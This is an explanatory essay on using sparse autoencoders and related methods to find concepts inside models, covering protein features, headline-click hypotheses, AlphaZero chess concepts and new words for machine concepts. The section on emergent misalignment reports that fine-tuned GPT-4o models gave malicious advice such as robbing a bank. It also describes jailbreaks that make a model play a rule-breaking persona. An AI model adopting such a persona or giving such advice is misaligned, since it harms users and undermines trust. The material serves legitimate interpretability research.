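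Lists are more complete in some fields than in others. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main collection of short functional motifs in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding motifs by experiment is laborious. When a list is that short, the lack of a match is weak evidence that a feature means nothing.

Simon and Zou published their unmatched features on a website along with the matched ones and looked for groups of features with similar directions. In one group, three features had no Swiss-Prot match, but all were active at particular sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules.

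They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features, whether or not they matched any of the 433 concepts, from proteins that activated each one to different degrees. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature, and the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. One description identified a spiral structure, the hexapeptide beta helix, for which Swiss-Prot has no annotation. The descriptions still relied on Swiss-Prot, because Claude received each protein's record, including its name, family and function, both when writing descriptions and when making predictions. It was therefore easier for the descriptions to go beyond the 433 concepts than beyond what biologists had already written about the proteins.

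Experiments can test a match between a feature and an annotation without reusing the annotations. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matches features to annotations such as "ATP binding site", then compares them with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. Proteins had lost more function when the mutation weakened a matched feature at more positions. The SAEs had not used those measurements, so the result is independent evidence that the features track something important to the protein's function.

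Researchers can also use a measured property to find features that have no name. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, looked for protein features that help with prediction tasks. Some of these features had no known link to a function, and the researchers suggest they may reflect unknown mechanisms. People still chose the property to predict, but they didn't have to describe the mechanism beforehand.

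## Concepts nobody specified: news headlines and a misaligned model

Researchers studying text can also start from an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and look for features that predict it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs are most useful for this kind of work, because they provide a list of candidates when the relevant concept isn't known in advance. Simpler methods usually do better when the task specifies the concept, as in "Does this text mention dogs?"

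The evidence for the first half of this claim is extensive. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task they picked the probe that did best on validation data. When they added SAE-based probes to the options, they picked one for 14 of the tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average improvement with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four simpler methods that detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) also worked better than an SAE for making a model mention a given concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

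Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest that the detection results are poor because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in an activation. A probe trained on the activation itself therefore has more information to use.

The split between known and unknown concepts isn't exact. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for misleading patterns and errors in datasets, which is closer to discovery than to detection. The SAEs looked promising until simpler methods gave similar results. The case for using SAEs for discovery therefore needs positive examples, and the main one comes from the same five researchers who wrote the position paper.

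### What makes people click on a headline

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present a method called HypotheSAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. One of their datasets comes from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing headlines, which randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. They paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each experiment, and the task was to predict which had the higher rate. They used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 4,400 for the final test.

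1. Embed the texts. An OpenAI embedding model turns each headline into 1,536 numbers.
2. Train the SAE. For the headlines they trained two small top-k SAEs, with 32 and 256 features, and pooled the features.
3. Select features. A regression predicts the winner from the differences between the two headlines' feature values. A penalty sets most of its coefficients to zero, and the researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
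4. Label them. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes the difference. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the label that best separates strong from weak examples when GPT-4o-mini applies it.
5. Test the labels. GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out headlines fit each label. A second regression, using these marks instead of the features, tests whether each label still predicts clicks when the other 19 are taken into account.

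The researchers train the SAE without the clicks, then use them to choose its settings and select the features.

One of the resulting hypotheses was that headlines get more clicks if they refer to being surprised, shocked or unprepared. Movva and colleagues measure the strength of such a link with a separation score:

S = (share of wins among texts that fit the label) − (share of wins among other texts)

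The surprise hypothesis scored 0.16, a gap like that between 60 and 44 per cent. On its own it is a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.56 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction). Other hypotheses described headlines that tended to lose, namely headlines with a question for the reader or a mention of environmental problems.

The other two datasets were restaurant reviews from Yelp, with their star ratings, and speeches from the US Congress, with the speaker's party. Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others. BERTopic groups texts into topics by their embeddings. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses directly from examples. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many passed the held-out test and, in brackets, how well all 20 together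 predicted the outcome (AUC for headlines and Congress, share of variance explained for Yelp).

| Method | Headlines | Congress | Yelp | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.70) | 15 (0.76) | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 8 (0.65) | 11 (0.58) | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 10 (0.64) | 12 (0.65) | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 5 (0.68) | 12 (0.78) | 20 of 60 |

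HypotheSAEs also cost less, at $1.29 for the Congress data compared with about $70 for NLParam and $11 for HypoGeniC. The higher cost limited those two methods to at most 20,000 training texts per dataset, which may have hurt their results on Yelp and Congress but not on the smaller headlines dataset.

The counts somewhat overstate the variety because at least four of the 15 successful Yelp hypotheses are about staff behavior. HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better, but some of its hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, nearly restate the rating.

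Movva and colleagues also checked whether their findings added anything to earlier research on the same data. An earlier study of the Upworthy headlines had produced five hypotheses with a combined AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 new ones raised it to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. Other researchers had already found that emotionally intense words attract clicks, so the surprise hypothesis makes a known pattern more specific. For Congress, they compared their hypotheses with 300 short phrases typical of one party. Of 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run, 28 still predicted the speaker's party after they accounted for those phrases.

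*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds this kind of check into step 3, so that the selection accounts for other variables the researcher names. A researcher could enter known explanations and look for features that add to them.

### Testing a hypothesis without the SAE

Once a concept has a name, people or language models can label new texts for it directly, without the SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues consider this a major strength of using SAEs for discovery. It also makes several problems from earlier sections less serious. The hypothesis about clicks could still be true even if the surprise feature didn't reappear with another seed, or if it missed some headlines that express surprise, as the feature for words starting with S missed "short".

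The test supports a claim about headlines, though, and gives little evidence about how the embedding model represents surprise. It also doesn't prove that surprise causes the clicks, because Upworthy randomised whole headlines, and headlines that mention shock may differ from the alternatives in other ways that the remaining hypotheses don't cover.

Movva and colleagues prove a result that explains why accurate labels matter. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the separation scores of a feature and its label can differ by at most

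δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) ÷ (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the concept)

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000 texts, its label fits 100, and 90 texts are in both groups. Precision and recall are both 0.9. The feature is inactive on 90 per cent of texts, and the label doesn't fit 90 per cent, so δ is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. If the feature's separation score is 0.30, the label's score must be at least 0.19.

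The guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful as labels get less accurate. In an experiment on Yelp, the best of ten labels for a feature had a median F1 of 0.79, which would make δ at least 0.21. Only one of the 15 successful headline hypotheses has a separation score larger than that, so the evidence for them comes mainly from the held-out test. Label accuracy still matters, because in the same Yelp experiment the most accurate labels explained 76 per cent of the variation in ratings and the least accurate explained 61 per cent.

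A held-out test that rejects bad hypotheses can't reveal missing ones, so Movva and colleagues also measured predictive performance after each step to see where information was lost. For headlines, the largest drop, 0.08 in AUC, came between the original embeddings and the SAE's features, which means the features had lost some information that helped predict clicks. Larger SAEs didn't recover it, possibly because there were too few headlines to train them on.

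### Looking for what changed in GPT-4o

The second example is a model behaviour called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

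To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o with text from its pretraining data. They kept this SAE fixed and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. For each feature i they computed

Δᵢ = (average value after fine-tuning) − (average value before)

The averages cover 44 questions that tend to bring out the bad behaviour. The researchers also averaged Δᵢ over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.

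A feature can increase as a side effect of fine-tuning without influencing the answers. They therefore steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation of every token:

x′ = x + s·fᵢ

A language model graded the answers. The researchers kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and adjusted the strength s for each so that at most 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. They ended up with ten features and only then worked out what these represented.

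### Reading the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues and OpenAI's o3 model read activating examples from public collections of web pages and chats. For the feature with the strongest effect, the web examples were mostly quotations from morally questionable people. In one, wartime airmen joke about firing at mansions on a mountainside. The chat examples included many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. The researchers named this feature "toxic persona".

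The name requires some interpretation, because the feature's strongest activity often doesn't fall on the offensive words, and one printed example is a news item about an award for sexist remarks, with no single character speaking. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the "persona" part separately. They had another model sort jailbreak prompts by whether they asked the chatbot to play a rule-breaking character. The feature's peak value separated the role-playing prompts from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93, and from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.96. This supports the name well, because the prompts came from a different collection than the examples that suggested it.

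Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic remarks in fiction. They probably made the list partly because of the choice of fine-tuning data. Eight of the nine models used for the ranking were fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice, which Wang and colleagues describe as often cartoonish. Fine-tuning on subtler errors tended to activate a feature for understatement instead.

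Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, but the researchers had selected the feature for that effect. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is a more independent test. They found that activating the feature in the original model improved its predictions of the wrong advice and worsened its predictions of nearly all the correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice would therefore tend to strengthen the feature. Their explanation is that the model had learned about such characters from its pretraining text, and that imitating one is an easy way to give bad advice but also leads the model to adopt the character's other habits.

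Soligo and colleagues found a direction that controls misalignment without an SAE, by subtracting average activations, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. Wang and colleagues' SAE provided separate features with examples that people could read, and they report that it helped them make progress faster than simpler methods would have.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares them with random controls. This is a stronger test of whether the persona existed beforehand, but it tests an idea that researchers already had.

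### What the researchers supplied

Both studies depend on people's choices at every stage.

| Choice | Headlines | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to explain | Which headline got more clicks | Malicious answers to 44 questions |
| Text used to train the SAE | Upworthy headlines | GPT-4o's pretraining text |
| Text used for labelling | Upworthy headlines | Public web pages and chats |
| Who wrote the labels | GPT-4o | Researchers and o3 |

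The outcome is a form of supervision because it determines which features researchers examine, but it doesn't specify which concept those features will represent. A researcher who expected questions to attract clicks would have used the same click data as one who expected surprise to, and could have used the same headlines and GPT-4o. By the test for hidden supervision, these choices reflect knowledge of the subject but not of the concept that emerged.

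It is less clear that nobody specified the concepts in the misalignment study. Its grader rated how "evil" each answer was, using instructions that mention murder, enslavement and racism. A feature selected for raising that score was likely to be about something unpleasant, so the grading criteria partly specified "toxic". They didn't specify a persona. Sarcasm wasn't part of the criteria either, because the grader put obviously satirical answers in a separate category that didn't count as misaligned.

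Smaller choices can bring in knowledge of the answer too. Movva and colleagues also tested their method on Wikipedia articles that editors had already sorted into topics, and they chose the activating examples so that the labels would be about as specific as those topics. This is hidden supervision, because finer topics would have called for different examples. It makes this test weaker evidence of discovery than the test on news headlines.

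A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), improves the comparison by using a second model, fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, to cancel out changes caused by the field. It takes the 200 features that increase most in each field and selects from them by hand, based on their explanations. A person who expects personas could easily favour explanations that mention them. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing their ten features for their effects and interpreting them afterwards.

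The training text limits the possible answers in both studies. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes a similar approach for economics, treats the SAE's training on an outside corpus as the step that generates the hypotheses. On this view, the economist uses their own data only to select from an existing list of hypotheses, which can't include a concept too rare in the corpus to get a feature.

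### Without the test questions

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that reliably produced it and had a grader that could recognise it. To see how much these advantages helped, they repeated the ranking without the 44 questions, using only examples from the fine-tuning data.

The toxic persona ranked 58th of the 2.1 million features, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the original ten were no longer in the top 1,000. Someone reading the top 100 could have found all four features. But the researchers didn't repeat the steering step without the questions, so that person would have had to judge from the examples alone which of the hundred mattered.

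The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the misalignment measured with the questions was still zero. But the feature was not very active when models fine-tuned on human-written data gave some misaligned answers, usually along with incoherent ones. A warning system based on it would probably have missed these cases.

Wang and colleagues cite a separate auditing exercise in which some teams used SAEs to identify a problem behaviour they had not known about. This is a stricter test of discovery because the auditors had to find the behaviour as well as its cause.

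### An unexpected answer or an unfamiliar concept

In a footnote, Peng, Movva and colleagues define a concept as "unknown" if the researcher can't specify beforehand that it answers the question. The concept may still be well understood. They give the example of surprise, which a researcher may understand without knowing that it predicts clicks.

HypotheSAEs therefore discovered a connection between a familiar concept and an outcome. Much of science consists of such discoveries. For example, people knew about mosquitoes and malaria long before anyone connected them. "Toxic persona" is similar, since chatbots playing bad characters were already familiar from jailbreaks. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the misaligned models.

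An unfamiliar concept is one that the researchers didn't have before, perhaps one without a word. Finding concepts that nobody specified isn't evidence that SAEs find unfamiliar ones, because the method for confirming a discovery is more likely to confirm familiar concepts. As with other automated labels, a feature for something GPT-4o had no concept for would probably get the closest familiar description. That label would predict clicks less well than the feature and might fail the test. Of the 60 hypotheses, 15 failed, some possibly for this reason, but a weak effect or overlap with another hypothesis would produce the same result.

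The measurements after each step give a rough idea of how much the labels miss. For the Congress speeches, replacing the 20 selected features with their labels did not reduce predictive performance, so ordinary phrases captured what made those features useful. For Yelp, the labels explained 6 percentage points less of the variation in ratings than the features did. Movva and colleagues suggest that this gap could come from imperfect labels, mistakes by GPT-4o-mini, or the detail lost when a yes-or-no mark replaces a feature's strength. Some features may also represent unfamiliar concepts, though nothing in the data favours this over the simpler explanations. Researchers could look for such concepts by examining features that predict the outcome well even though every label tried for them predicts it badly.

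Some discoveries fall between the two kinds. One Congress hypothesis describes speeches that criticise government spending by contrasting needs at home with actions abroad. Each part is familiar, but few people would have thought to list the combination. Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who used methods closely related to SAEs to study how a language model adds 36 and 59. One feature active during the addition responded to sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. People don't normally group sums that way, but they understand the category once someone describes it.

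## Concepts without a name: what AlphaZero taught chess grandmasters

People can learn a pattern from examples before anyone puts it into words. Chess coaches rely on this when they give a student several puzzles on one theme. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) used puzzles to teach four grandmasters patterns found inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Their method uses neither an SAE nor written labels, so a concept doesn't have to match a known phrase to be found and taught.

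AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), trained probes on its activations and found many human chess concepts encoded there. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, which nobody could have specified in advance for a probe.

### Comparing chosen and rejected lines of play

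AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and many worse ones. If a concept motivates the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there than in the rejected lines. Schut and colleagues assume that the concept is a direction v in the network's activations and solve this problem:

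make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, with v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a rejected line. As with an SAE's penalty, minimising ‖v‖₁ favours a direction with few non-zero entries. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

A vector of zeros would also satisfy these inequalities, so a practical version needs a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap is 1 and activations have two entries:

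| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | v₁ ≥ 1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1 |

The smallest solution is v = (1, 0). If a second rejected line reaches (3.5, 0) at step 2, it adds the requirement −0.5v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1. The solution (1, 0) doesn't meet this requirement, so the smallest solution becomes (1.33, 1.67). Every extra comparison can rule out more directions, so Schut and colleagues used rejected lines that branch off at several points. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

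To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers took positions from its own games and kept those where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other.

### Filtering for concepts that are learnable and new

A direction found this way may fit only the position it came from. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from them. Before training, this version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

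In the reported training runs, students learned much faster from a concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of the concept's positions, a student played unseen ones as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. Requiring students to start below 20 per cent agreement eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

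The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions of each. They then tried to rebuild every concept direction from k directions of one set or the other:

novelty = (error using grandmaster games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

If the errors are 0.40 and 0.25, the novelty score is the difference, 0.15. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the learning filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the learning filter, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

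A similar comparison determined which layers they searched. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. In layer 23, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The two layers they checked in between showed almost no gap.

A direction is therefore "novel" if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, when both are represented in AlphaZero's network. Grandmasters may already know the idea but rarely get the chance to play it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since almost any new idea will resemble a known one, such as a sacrifice. They argue that a familiar idea can still be new in a particular kind of position.

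### Four players and 13 concepts

All four grandmasters held or had held a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

1. The players solved a first set of puzzles without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

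A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which doesn't match its own counts.) Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

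Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for whole-number changes with this average and this pattern of rises and falls. A gain of 0.85 could still be statistically significant, but much less clearly. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

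Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the players had learned these particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level search for unusual ideas anyway. That's plausible, but measuring the effect would require a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to equally hard, unrelated positions. The researchers made a comparison of this kind for the student networks but not for the grandmasters. The new puzzles could also have been easier by chance, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. They fairly describe the result as a proof of concept.

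### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the squares around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

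In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first and described part of the second plan as "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. They warn that this description may be incomplete and say it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the concept's direction with those of concepts that people had already labelled and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but these links don't define the concept.

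### The choices that people still made

The researchers chose the layers, the length of the lines, the cut-off for counting a line as clearly worse and the 20 per cent limit for students. They assumed that a concept is a single direction with few non-zero entries, and that one concept can explain a plan. They acknowledge that their results could miss concepts that take other forms and plans that combine several concepts.

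Most of these choices are general assumptions rather than hidden supervision, because someone interested in pawn structure and someone interested in attacks on the king could have used the same settings. Filtering with grandmaster games does bring in human knowledge, but it removes concepts that people already use in play. Using Swiss-Prot to choose a protein SAE, as Simon and Zou did, had the opposite effect because it favoured the SAE that best matched known biology.

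The method still favours concepts that can be learned, because a direction that was useful to AlphaZero but too hard for its earlier versions to learn would not have been shown to the grandmasters. The work was also easier because chess has a strong reference for the right move. Ordinary text usually has no equivalent for checking whether a reader has understood an unfamiliar feature.

### SAE features that fit no phrase

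If no short phrase predicts when an SAE feature is active, its label scores badly and researchers are likely to set the feature aside as noise. This may have happened to some of the features that experts judged incoherent in the study by Kim and colleagues. Researchers might well have set AlphaZero's concepts aside too if each had needed a six-word description.

A low score doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, though. The features from Heap and colleagues' noise control also scored near chance, and they represented no concept. Distinguishing an unfamiliar concept from noise requires tests that don't use labels.

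One option is to check whether the feature recurs with other seeds, although a rare concept may fail this test and an artefact of the training text may pass it.

Researchers can also change the feature's value and compare the effect on the network's output with that of an equally large change to another feature. Liu and Deng used this kind of comparison for features with recognisable output tokens, and researchers could also use it for features without them. A consistent effect would show that the network responds to the feature's direction. Joshi and colleagues point out that it wouldn't show that the direction carries one distinct concept, because a single direction can mix several concepts and other parts of the network may produce the same effect.

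Researchers could test whether a feature follows a pattern that people can pick up by having them learn from examples, as the grandmasters did. Volunteers could study 15 texts that activate the feature and 15 that don't, then sort 40 new ones. If they sorted 70 per cent correctly, while volunteers who had studied randomly grouped texts stayed near 50 per cent, the feature would follow some learnable pattern, even if nobody could describe it. But the pattern might be as shallow as a repeated word, and the feature for "hand" in a network with random weights would pass easily. The test is therefore more informative for features that also affect the output of a trained network.

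A language model could replace the volunteers, but the number of examples would matter more. A feature's activity is a fixed function of the text, so a flexible enough model could learn to predict even a meaningless feature given enough examples. Schut and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using few positions and comparing what the student learned from them with what it learned from random positions.

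### Seven days in a circle

Even features with good labels can belong to a structure that their labels don't describe. In 2024, Engels and colleagues examined groups of related SAE features in language models, rather than single features, and found that the days of the week form a circle, an unexpected structure in a very familiar concept.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, and one feature points towards Monday. Its value is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and negative on the other four days. After ReLU, the feature is active only from Sunday to Tuesday. An explainer could reasonably call it "the start of the week", and the label would score well. But the circle appears only when someone plots the activations in both dimensions.

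Joshi and colleagues note that when a concept occupies several dimensions, probes trained on different data may each find a different direction. Each direction is a valid but incomplete view of the same structure. We can easily recognise the days of the week in a group of features because we know their order. When a concept is unfamiliar, the shape formed by several dull-looking features might be the only clue that they belong together.

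### What an interpreter can discover

Joshi and colleagues argue that what people can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which a person can tell apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Reading the examples that activate a feature, for instance, can't show what the feature does to the model's output.

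The variation in the data matters too, as in the example where all the French texts are recipes. Joshi and colleagues conclude that supervision still enters without labels, through the interactions that a method relies on and through the interpretation afterwards.

The main interaction in the chess study was comparing lines of play. This suits concepts that guide a plan, but would probably miss a concept that AlphaZero represents if it doesn't affect the choice between lines. The effect of the interaction on which concepts are found is a broader idea than hidden supervision, because a researcher can choose an interaction without having any particular concept in mind. It implies that a new kind of experiment may reveal concepts that a larger dictionary wouldn't.

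### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for concepts that machines have and people don't. (Been Kim also worked on the chess study.) They argue that new words would also discourage people from reading familiar concepts into a model. If researchers call a neuron that roughly tracks sentiment a "sentiment neuron", readers will assume that it tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment. An invented name reminds them that the overlap may be partial.

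They also describe a way to teach a language model a new word. They add a token to the model's vocabulary and put it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". They then train only that token's vector on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, which define the word's meaning without a written definition. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

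In one experiment, Google's Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them. They paired its highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained the new word to capture the difference. When asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma produced answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when asked for answers that were extremely not "good". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not "good", Gemma refused, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The word helped them notice something about the model's preferences, though the difference in average scores is modest.

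A follow-up tested the method on seven concepts that people had chosen. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained one word per concept for Gemma 3 4B. They then asked the model to explain each word or give synonyms, and put its answers into the prompt in place of the word. They measured success as

share of gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) ÷ (score of training examples − normal score)

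| Concept | New word | Model's long explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The row for "like" is the most relevant to unnamed features, because the new word worked almost perfectly while the model's own explanation closed only a third of the gap. A model can therefore respond reliably to something it describes badly, even when a person could describe it in five words.

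Some explanations worked even though they look wrong to a human reader. The model described its new word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". That isn't what wrong means, but the description produced wrong answers even more effectively than the new word did. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word for one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

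Replacing the word with the model's explanation therefore tests only how the explanation affects a model, not whether a person would understand it.

All seven concepts already had names, so these experiments show that new words can represent known concepts but don't show that they can reveal unfamiliar ones. The original proposal allows for pairs that differ in a way people don't yet understand. Researchers could, for instance, build the pairs from texts with high and low values of an unexplained SAE feature, then use the resulting word in prompts to see what changes.

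### If nobody can state the concept

One objection here is that we can't understand what we can't describe. Hewitt and colleagues reply that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at length, but that a single word is easier to reuse and combine. Speakers of a language without the word "house" could still describe houses, but they would find it harder to talk about houseboats. Hewitt and colleagues make a good case for new words, but they concede much of the objection by treating a new word as a convenient name for something that people could eventually describe.

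A concept is hard to check until people can define it. Two people who have learned it from examples may disagree about a new case and have no definition to settle it. They could use the SAE feature to decide, but then every gap in the feature would become part of the concept, including gaps like the one in the feature for words starting with S, which misses "short". Movva and colleagues could test their hypotheses about headlines without the SAE only because each hypothesis was a sentence. An unnamed feature can predict clicks just as well, but an editor couldn't do much with it.

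The objection is weaker for skills, because a chess player who finds better moves has gained something even if no one can explain why. Players may also find words for an idea only after discussing many games. But without a definition, failures are hard to interpret. The grandmaster who improved from 0 to 2 still missed two of the four puzzles. The player might have misunderstood the concept, or the four puzzles might not have shared a concept.
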